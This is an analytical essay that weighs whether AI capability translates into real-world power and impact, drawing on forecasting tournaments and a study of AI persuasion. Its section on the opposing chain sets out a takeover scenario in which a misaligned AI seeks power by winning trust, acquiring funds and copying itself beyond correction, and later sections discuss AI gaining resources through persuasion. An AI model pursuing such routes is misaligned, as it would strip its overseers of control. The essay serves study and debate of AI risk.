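# Does limited real-world influence make AI systems safe? Skeptical arguments about AI power and their assumptions

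## What is the argument that powerful AI would change little?

Most disputes about the dangers of artificial intelligence concern how capable the systems will become. Some skeptics instead grant that AI may come to outthink people, and perhaps even become superintelligent (far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), but deny that this would change civilization much, or at least not quickly. Some of them also conclude that AI is therefore safe. That conclusion matters for policy, because a government that accepts it has little reason to slow the development of AI or prepare for losing control of it, and can wait to deal with harms as they appear.

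Until recently, the more common objection was that AI could not do the things people feared, but that objection is now much weaker. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that forecasters with a proven record, in a 2022 tournament, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025. He also cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of the length of software tasks that leading systems complete half the time. That length, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need, has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report of November 5, 2026, on Anthropic, a leading AI developer. The report found that progress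 there, as scored on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to reach that figure, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. Even with that caveat, the objection looks fragile, and skeptics who follow the field now argue more about speed and scale.

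The older doubt, that AI will remain incapable, survives in a narrower form. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated METR's measurements on November 20, included work that calls for judgment. METR staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks than the benchmark curves suggest, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him on how uneven performance is, estimating that the company's agents succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing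 the code that serves models to users. But it also reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, from 23% in March to 46% in October, which makes it hard to justify a forecast that AI will remain incapable.

### Capability, power and impact

Capability means the tasks a system can do when someone tests it. Power is the ability to achieve one's goals, even against opposition. Impact is the change AI makes in the world, intended or not, whoever directs the AI.

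Suppose an AI system reads the source code of widely used software and prints a list of security flaws. According to Williams, AI systems found thousands of previously unknown flaws in 2026. If the system runs on a machine with no network connection, owns nothing and cannot follow up on anything it prints, it has almost no power despite being highly capable, because its operator can throw the list away and the system can do nothing about it. The list can still have a large impact, all of it directed by people. If the operator passes it to the people who maintain the software, hospitals and banks become harder to attack. If an extortion gang gets hold of it, some of those hospitals may have to close for a week.

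Evidence that a system has little power is therefore not, by itself, evidence that AI has little impact. "Influence" can mean either power or impact, so it is easy to argue about one and draw a conclusion about the other.

### The argument step by step

Assembled from several writers, none of whom defends the whole of it, the argument runs:

1. Power depends mostly on things other than intelligence, such as money, allies, legal standing and control of physical resources.
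2. Nobody, however clever, can talk people into giving up much.
3. An AI acts only where people let it, and they can withdraw permission.
4. Even great capability changes the world slowly.
5. So AI will have little effect.
6. What has little effect cannot do catastrophic harm.
7. So AI is safe.

Much of the material for premises 1 and 3 comes from Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final.) Grace stresses how much a person's power depends on the access and standing that society grants. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, put premise 1 more bluntly in October 2026, when he told Liron Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* that humanity would "easily, trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center."

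Skeptics can cite elections in support of premise 2. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) note that many people predicted an imminent risk of AI manipulating elections, and that this has not materialized. That is evidence about the systems and campaigns of the time, but it is little evidence about what a much more persuasive system could do.

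Premises 3 and 4 are closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's own thesis. They write that a long causal chain runs from a gain in capability to a change in society. AI does good or harm only when someone deploys it (puts it to use with some set of permissions), so individuals, firms and governments get many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI's power also lie outside the system, in what others allow it to do and in how institutions work, so the system could not remove them by improving its own design.

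The first three premises are about power, and each rules out a different way for an AI to get it: outwitting people, persuading them, or going around them. The argument needs all three, because an AI that fails to persuade people but succeeds in breaking into computers still has power. Premise 4 is about impact, and it is the only premise that limits what people do with AI as well as what AI does by itself. Step 5 has a gap, because "effect" there has to mean impact for step 6 to follow, and the first three premises don't rule out a large impact. The system that prints software flaws satisfies all three and can still contribute to a disaster. Step 5 therefore depends entirely on premise 4, but changes that come slowly can still be large.

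### Never, slowly, or only if people choose well

"AI will have little effect" can mean that AI never changes much, that it changes a great deal but over decades, or that it does little damage if people choose well where and how to use it. Step 6 depends on the first meaning, because a slow transformation can still end badly, and a forecast that assumes good choices doesn't show that people will make them.

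It is hard to find anyone who accepts the premise of superintelligence and also holds that it would never matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' published statements into camps, and the one closest to this view is the "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over human tasks without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. Members of this camp range from those who expect partial automation to those who expect AI to replace nearly all human labor, leaving people in the economy as owners and consumers. The end of most paid work would be a large change, but the camp agrees that AI will not give one actor a weapon that can defeat everyone else or cause human extinction.

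The claim that change will be slow has the most careful defenders. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor first set out their view, compares AI with electricity and the internet and expects its transformative effects to take decades. They present this as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and say they do not know what comes after the period they describe. They do not accept the premise of superintelligence, since they regard the idea as incoherent in its usual form, though they think their framework would still hold if AI improved its own capabilities. They also do not reach step 7. They devote part of the essay to accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend), and they ask governments to build resilience against catastrophe.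 In the later guide, they add that chatbots have already had social effects that surprised most observers, and that this unpredictability makes AI a more serious challenge for institutions.

Others also expect slow change but offer less theory for it. Lee Cyrano, a caller on Shapira's live show *Liron's 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC's Datacenter Ban* (March 2026), expects superintelligence but does not think it will matter "for decades". In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania counts himself among those who see AI as a normal technology. He says the two sides differ partly in the evidence they use, with his side looking at market indicators and the other listening to people who work in the industry.

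Narayanan and Kapoor are also among those who say the outcome depends on people choosing well. They write that the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the system. The words in brackets add a recommendation, which people can ignore. Korman's confidence is also conditional, because it assumes that the early AI failures are survivable and that somebody acts on them. He expects AI to cause real harm through security failures, and each failure to give people a chance to learn and to stop what is going wrong. As a last resort, he imagines a drone strike on a company that can no longer stop its own system.

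Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, doesn't fit neatly into any of these readings. He has argued at times that AI as general as human intelligence may already exist. Yet in September 2026 he told Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" that is prominent because of science fiction. He did not rule it out, but put it in the same category as an alien landing. His list of real existential risks includes biological warfare, and Amadori and colleagues count bioweapons among the nearer-term dangers of advanced AI. An AI that helped people make them would increase a risk on Kaplan's own list, and so have an impact without having any power of its own.

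Grace should not be counted as a supporter of any version of step 5, although skeptics can use her arguments. She lists gaps in the case for existential risk and says that a gap is "not necessarily unfillable". In one future she describes, AI systems stay weak because they lack rights, information and positions of trust, but she adds that they might still take power in the long run if nothing else changed. In 2022 she thought that, overall, existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, and she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

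### The market argument

Prakash Narayanan (a different person from Arvind Narayanan) reaches step 7 without step 5. A former investment banker who comments on AI as @8teAPi, he debated Liron Shapira on Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates* in November 2026. He accepts nearly everything that most skeptics dispute. He expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI, within a year. He thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual human, and he gives a 5% chance that silicon substrates will have replaced all human bodies by 2050. Yet he first put his probability of doom by 2050 at "probably 0%", then allowed "maybe 5% on the high end". Shapira summarized it as "literally zero".

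His reason is that AI is a multiplayer game, in which many companies build systems that have to compete for resources. An AI that improves itself still needs data centers, which take time and money to build. He therefore concludes that no single AI can get far enough ahead to control the future. He calls scenarios where this happens perpetual motion machines, because they leave out where the money and energy come from.

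This argument has some force against a takeover by one system within days or weeks, because power plants and chip factories take time to build. It is much weaker against anything slower. The check works only while people control the money that pays for this infrastructure and rival AI systems oppose one another, and an AI that earned or stole funds could pay for the infrastructure itself. In one of the routes to disempowerment that Amadori and colleagues describe, people gradually cede control as AI replaces them across economic, political and social functions. Customers would willingly pay for every data center along that route. Competition would speed up the process, because a firm that kept its human staff would lose to one that did not.

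Part of the disagreement may also be about what "doom" means. Narayanan told Shapira that all biological creatures might die, but ruled out the death of all humans. Both can be true only if people live on in silicon, which many listeners would not consider safe.

### The opposing chain

People who fear losing control of AI argue that capability leads to power and power to catastrophe. Two well-known versions appear in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. The argument is that companies have strong incentives to build systems that plan and act on their own, but no known method ensures that these systems pursue the aims their makers intended. A misaligned system has reason to seek power, because money, computers and allies help with almost any aim. If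 it is capable enough, it succeeds, for instance by winning people's trust, acquiring funds and copying itself to other machines, and people can then no longer correct it. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as expecting systems that emerge from a loop of self-improvement to develop new weapons very quickly and overpower human civilization with ease, though the article also calls many premises of such forecasts hotly contested. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes premise 4, denying both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress. In another variant, people stay in charge of the AI and are themselves the danger. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", in which the first state or company to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over all the others.

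A skeptic can accept that AI systems may become very capable, and even that their aims may be misaligned, but dispute the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system could turn its intelligence into power.

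## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

Elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Grace uses this example against the common argument that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so anything more intelligent than humans would dominate humans. If intelligence reliably led to control, the more intelligent species should dominate in other pairings too, but often it doesn't.

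The example of elephants and gnats is a weaker objection than it looks, because the two hardly compete for anything. Humans and elephants are a better comparison. Elephants are far stronger, yet people decide where they may live and have nearly wiped them out in several countries. People have had less success against small, fast-breeding rivals such as mosquitoes, which spread malaria, a disease that still kills more than half a million people a year. A large lead in intelligence has therefore given humans great power over some species but rather little over others.

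### Clever people and powerful people

Grace finds that intelligence and power are also only loosely connected among humans. By her rough figures, someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". She also notices that many people who become rich or famous through their minds are writers, songwriters and comedians, who display their cleverness. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, become rich or famous less often. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it that way should bring at least as much wealth or fame as displaying it, though she concedes that the pattern may only reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few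 winners.

An AI may also start with no money, allies or social standing. Trust is a particular problem because nobody can yet verify an AI system's aims, so an employer may prefer a person with simpler tools even where the AI would do the job as well. Grace grants that a big enough advantage in performance would outweigh this lack of trust.

Earnings are an imperfect guide to what intelligence can do, because even a brilliant employee has only one person's working hours to sell, while an AI's operator can run thousands of copies. People may also be too similar in intelligence for comparisons among them to reveal much. A study of whether height matters in basketball would find little if every player were between 190 and 192 centimeters tall.

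Grace answers this objection with evidence from chess. In the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as much. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, which implies a ratio of 100,000 to one. According to guesses she takes from an online chess forum, amateur play is 400 to 2,800 points above random moves. So the range of human performance is wide, even compared with the gap between random moves and amateur play. Computers also took about four decades to cross the human range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and beating the world champion in 1997.

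This shows that people can differ enormously at a mental task. But chess ratings measure years of practice as well as ability, and nobody has shown that the abilities that matter for gaining power vary as much. The width of the human range also doesn't indicate how far above it a machine can go. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander measures chess programs' lead over humans by the handicap they can give. When the programs first beat the world champion, playing one pawn short would have erased their lead. Now they can give up about 2.4 pawns. A lead of three pawns would be roughly three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

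### Brains and inherited knowledge

In *Better without AI*, the writer David Chapman objects that for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. He writes that technologies that gave people much power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and that the huge increase in power since the Industrial Revolution almost certainly did not come from people being born smarter. He credits cultural evolution, in which people pass on useful practices and gradually improve them.

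Grace makes the same point with two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an average person in 21st-century America, can have drinks delivered from across an ocean. Grace writes that human-level intelligence on its own yields "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Nearly all of Bob's advantage comes from the intelligence of the people who lived between Alice and him, and from the trade, banking and communications that let him cooperate with millions of strangers.

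Grace argues that geniuses today live much as other people do because everyone buys from the same stock of technology. She concludes that an AI twice as smart as any human would not have technology twice as good, but could at best afford a larger share of what is already on sale. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and when the mathematician John von Neumann joined, he "did not reduce it to an afternoon". Grace thinks people who expect a somewhat superhuman AI to invent better weapons by itself are confusing what a person can do with what a society can do, and are off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

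Chapman's history shows that intelligence needs culture, but it doesn't rule out that culture also depends on intelligence. Chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate knowledge but have accumulated very little, presumably because they lack whatever lets people learn from one another so well. Chapman also understates what early humans achieved. Long before farming, people with stone tools and fire had spread across most of the world's land and hunted animals many times their size.

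More importantly, a new AI system, unlike Alice, can start by reading most of what people have written down. Grace accepts this, and her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If so, she acknowledges, an argument that culture matters more than individual brains leaves AI in a stronger position. But she notes that people never write down some of this knowledge. They learn by copying colleagues, and they use objects designed with knowledge they lack, as a factory owner does. An AI could learn much of this too, but only if people gave it the same opportunities as a human worker.

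The Manhattan Project comparison also depends on how many AI systems there are. Grace applies it to a single system or a handful, and says it doesn't rule out rapid progress by a group that is collectively more capable than a large number of people. She writes that AI systems that together amount to slightly more than one von Neumann could not take over the world, but systems equal to a million human civilizations probably could. She thinks the usual argument for existential risk skips the empirical question of where AI will fall between those extremes, and when. In one possible future she describes, AI does only a minuscule share of the world's thinking at first and takes several decades to reach a majority, and people get plenty of practice at dealing with its attempts to gain power.

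That future depends on AI labor growing slowly. But once a company has trained a system, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, so it can go from a thousand expert programmers to ten thousand without anyone spending twenty years raising and teaching them. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, rather than doing physics. Replacing the project's thinking would therefore take far fewer than a hundred thousand copies, although no number of copies could have done the physical construction.

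In some fields, society can do only what its best individual can do. Grace gives the example of a mathematics problem of difficulty 10 in a world where several people can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10. Humanity as a whole cannot solve it either, so an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician would be ahead of everyone. AI has already had success with important open problems in mathematics, which Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, cites as a reason for changing his mind about what language models can do.

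Grace's last comparison is with corporations. They pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond any individual, yet few people expect them to end civilization. Anyone who expects that of AI has to explain the difference. Grace suggests some possible explanations, including that a corporation consists of people, who can restrain it. Its employees can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and the corporation cannot think faster than they do. A large organization of AI copies would lack those restraints unless someone built them in.

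### Many kinds of intelligence

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea that anything could be generally more intelligent than humans. He argues that intelligence is not a single scale on which machines are about to overtake humans. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of thinking unlike ours, much as propeller planes with fixed wings flew in a way that no bird does. He also argues from engineering trade-offs that a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

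Even if Kelly is right that intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale, AI could still overpower people. A system can outperform the best humans at a hundred different tasks even if no one knows how to combine the results into one score. To overpower people, it needs an advantage only in the abilities that decide a particular contest. A squirrel's memory for acorns gives it no power over people, but a system unmatched at finding software flaws and planning ahead could be dangerous even if it could not do simple manual tasks.

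Later evidence weakens his rule about generalists. He wrote the essay soon after his book *The Inevitable* (2016), when the most impressive AI systems were specialists. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that the systems that now compete with expert human forecasters use the same large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) as the rest of the AI boom. Specialized additions still help, so the trade-off remains, but it did not stop general systems from reaching expert level in forecasting.

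Kelly also asks why anyone assumes that intelligence can keep growing. Temperature, speed and space are all finite, and he sees no evidence that the maximum for intelligence is far above the human level. Joseph Carlsmith, who warns of power-seeking AI, thinks human cognition is nowhere near any hard limit. Carlsmith's view is plausible because the brain evolved under tight constraints. It is made of living cells, runs on about 20 watts and has to be small enough at birth to pass through a human pelvis. A data center can use millions of times as much power, and its parts exchange signals far faster than neurons do. But even minds much better than ours in general might not be much better at every task, because some tasks leave little room for improvement.

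### Headroom

Headroom is the room for improvement above human level. Noughts and crosses has none, since two careful people always draw and a superintelligence could not do better. Grace also gives the example of the fork, which she guesses is already 95% as good as a fork can be. Complicated tasks can have little headroom too. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring it grow until they ruin the forecast. According to the Hindustan Times, weather forecasts become no better than chance at about 15 days. Greater intelligence would not let an AI forecast much further ahead than that.

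Other tasks have plenty of headroom. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was predictable that machines would do arithmetic far faster. Tasks limited by thinking speed also have headroom, since someone who thinks twice as fast can finish them in half the time. On balance, Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the fields that matter, but she doesn't think this is obvious.

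If both sides in a contest improve equally, neither gains an advantage, and in that sense the contest has no headroom. Grace describes a possible future in which "incredible virtual prosecutors meet incredible virtual defense attorneys" and trials turn out as they did before. Similarly, better advertisements meet more resistant customers. But people worried about power are concerned with what happens when only one side improves. A contest then has as much headroom as any task, because the better side keeps winning. The trials in Grace's example stay balanced only as long as both sides can get equally good AI that actually works for them.

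People also have tools, and Grace thinks the fair comparison is between an AI acting by itself and people who use AI. An AI artist would have been vastly faster than an illustrator in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using the image generators of late 2022. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people working with AI. The comparison is reassuring for large, slow decisions, where a person has time to consult a tool and think about the answer. Grace makes an exception for fast-moving situations. Computer attacks are an example, since a defender who stops to read each recommendation may be too late.

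### Forecasting as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of headroom led them to a testable prediction. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think that chance plays a large part in such events, so every forecast has some "irreducible error", and that trained people are already close to that limit. Alexander, who generally disagrees with them, quotes the passage in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* and says he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation.

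Forecasting is a good test of whether greater intelligence brings greater power, because anyone who makes plans has to judge what is likely to happen, and because forecasting skill can be measured. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") and a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") give probabilities for the same questions. The bots cannot see the Pros' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten top bots and compares them with the Pros' combined forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score per question in each season. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

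| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | -11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | -8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | -17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | -20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 | No |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, the gap between the Pros and the bots was wide and showed no sign of closing, but a year later it had almost disappeared. In spring 2026 the Pros were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still finished above every bot that spring, but by summer only four did.

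Bots also gained on humans in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament open to both. In spring, humans took the first two places and a bot came third. In July, forecasters on the site put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. A bot won it on September 5, and other bots came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reports. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and it beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. However, a single Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal, and the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

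ForecastBench, a separate and ongoing comparison, produced a more disputed result. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters do best when they work in teams and revise their answers. The company also suspected the AI systems of relying on betting markets. In an earlier analysis by the institute, one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it could see.

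Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticisms are reasonable, and the institute itself warns that its 2024 baseline is growing less reliable. The Metaculus comparison avoids the most serious part of this problem because it uses teams of professionals and collects new human forecasts every season. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's earlier results, in which the Pros led by a large margin, as evidence for its side, but the results from the two seasons of 2026 no longer support it.

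As of December 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is still correct as they worded it, because bots have caught up with trained teams but have not clearly beaten them. The tournaments are an imperfect test of a claim about geopolitics, since many of the questions concern matters such as car deliveries and stock market listings. It is harder to tell whether Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is right. If skilled people are close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, bots should level off about where they are now. But bots on their way to far higher scores would also pass through human level, and the change between spring and summer is too small to show which is happening. Alexander thinks another year or two should settle it, and he puts the odds that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70 to 30.

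Bots are also weaker at conditional forecasting, which matters especially for power because someone choosing between plans needs to know what would happen under each. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters.

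Even if AI does go further, the gain on each question may be small. Daniel Reeves and colleagues found in 2010 that betting markets predicted football results and film revenues only 3% to 6% better than simple statistical models. Alexander objects that sports leagues keep matches unpredictable, for example by capping what teams can spend on players, so sport is a poor guide to world affairs. His own estimates are still modest. He guesses that if a market gave a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible AI forecaster would, on average, give it between 54% and 62%. He admits that this is rough arithmetic, done partly with the help of AI.

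Small advantages can accumulate, however. If a bettor is right 54% of the time at even odds and stakes 8% of their money each time, a typical run of 1,000 bets would multiply that money about 25 times. Something like this has already happened on a larger scale. A developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting startup, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. The money went to the developer rather than to his AI. He told Alexander that he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already used up the limited supply of badly priced bets on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were starting to compete with him.

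### How much can intelligence make up for?

People who disagree about whether a clever AI could overcome its lack of money and allies may be making different assumptions about how much intelligence counts. A simple formula shows how much this matters. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose that each side's strength in a contest is

strength = intelligence^a × resources

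where a sets how steeply strength rises with intelligence. A side with a thousandth of its opponent's resources draws level when its intelligence is greater by a factor of 1,000^(1/a). If a is 0.5, it needs 1,000,000 times its opponent's intelligence. If a is 1, it needs 1,000 times, and if a is 3, it needs only 10 times. Someone who has a low value in mind will find the idea of an AI takeover absurd, while someone with a high value will think it hard to avoid.

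Nobody has measured a, and Kelly's objection applies here too, because "ten times as intelligent" has no clear meaning without an agreed scale of intelligence. The value of a must also vary from one contest to another. Chess is unusual in that people can measure how much material skill is worth, and the 2.4 pawns that the best programs can give up are a small part of a player's army. No amount of skill lets a player checkmate with only a king. In hacking, by contrast, one unnoticed flaw can let a few people into a network that cost billions to build and defend. Grace's evidence about salaries and politicians comes from contests that strictly limit what a clever person can do, so it may be weak evidence about contests where a new idea can bypass the other side's resources.

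The formula also treats resources as fixed, whereas people usually worry that an intelligent system would acquire more of them. Grace separates two claims, using two people, Charlotte and David, as an example. One is that if Charlotte has more control than David now, her share will tend to grow. The other is that if she is more intelligent, her share will grow even if David starts with more. Grace finds both questionable and knows of no theoretical reason to expect intelligence to matter more than other advantages in the long run.

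There is reason to expect greater intelligence to bring greater power when the gains compound. If Charlotte's intelligence lets her resources repeatedly double relative to David's, ten doublings close a thousandfold gap, whatever the value of a. But she must be able to keep what she earns. Grace expects AI systems to work without wages and their owners to collect the proceeds, as the developer at Preseen did. An AI in that position could become very productive but stay poor unless it took people's resources or persuaded people to hand them over.

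## How well can AI change people's minds?

An AI that could talk people into giving it money, passwords or authority would not need to start with any. The second premise of the skeptical argument is that nobody, however clever, can talk people into giving up much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower claim that experiments can test. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They intended this prediction, like their one about forecasting, to help show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

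Narayanan and Kapoor call self-interest the critical part of the prediction and think people often overlook it. Their example is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, an earlier study that included tests of persuasion. In some tests, people only had to report whether they believed a claim. In others, they could give up a £20 bonus to charity, which plenty of people would do without persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could get someone to do something dangerous. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, dismisses the prediction as baseless and argues that events are already proving it wrong.

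Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not outperform trained humans at persuasion could be right even if the premise that people are too stubborn to give up much is false. The premise applies to any persuader, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that fraudsters talk people out of their life savings and cult leaders talk followers into leaving their homes and families. If an AI merely equaled such people but could hold thousands of conversations at once, the prediction would still be right, but the premise would be untenable.

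### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average and could not match professional debaters. But their own four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, found that AI was more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, preregistered all four, meaning they filed their plans before collecting any data.

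In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated the position again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a person or to one of several leading AI models, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers measured each persuader's effect as the change in agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points (here, points on the 0 to 100 scale). A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes.

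Four kinds of people competed against the AI:

- The random laypeople came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research.
- The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 laypeople who had competed over four rounds to change strangers' minds.
- The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.
- The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them had been world champions. They also chose the ten issues, by voting for the positions they expected to argue best.

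All of them could earn extra money for performing well. The best tenth of the random laypeople earned an extra £10. In each of the other groups, the top four won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation. This bonus averaged a little over £8 and was larger when their persuasive effect was larger relative to the AI's.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
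|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | Four days' notice, after about 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Canvassers | 19 | £140 | Seven days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, eight paid hours of research, about five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved people by about 13 points, and even the debaters had less than two-thirds of that effect. The researchers also estimated the individual effects of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and none matched the AI. The best reached 9.9 points, four below the AI. AI was also more persuasive than humans on all ten issues. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on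 the group of persuaders.

Players of board games have improved by studying the programs that beat them, so the researchers tried the same with persuasion. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. For any point in those conversations, they could also see what the AI would have written. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Compared with the AI conversations in the same experiment, they had been 6.0 points behind before coaching and were 4.1 behind after it. (The table gives a smaller gap before coaching because it pools the AI conversations from three experiments.)

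### Speed and the number of claims

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds to write. The AI replied in less than a second with 294 words. To find out how much speed and length mattered, the researchers added a version of the AI to the second experiment whose messages averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

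Message for message, then, the AI was only about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters. There is little sign here that AI can write messages no one can resist. But people who use AI to persuade have no reason to slow it down, so the full-speed result is the one that matters in practice.

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed helps AI persuade people because it lets the AI make more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Slowing it down also lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation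 in persuasive effect. Each doubling of the number of claims went with about the same gain, so later claims added much less than earlier ones. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

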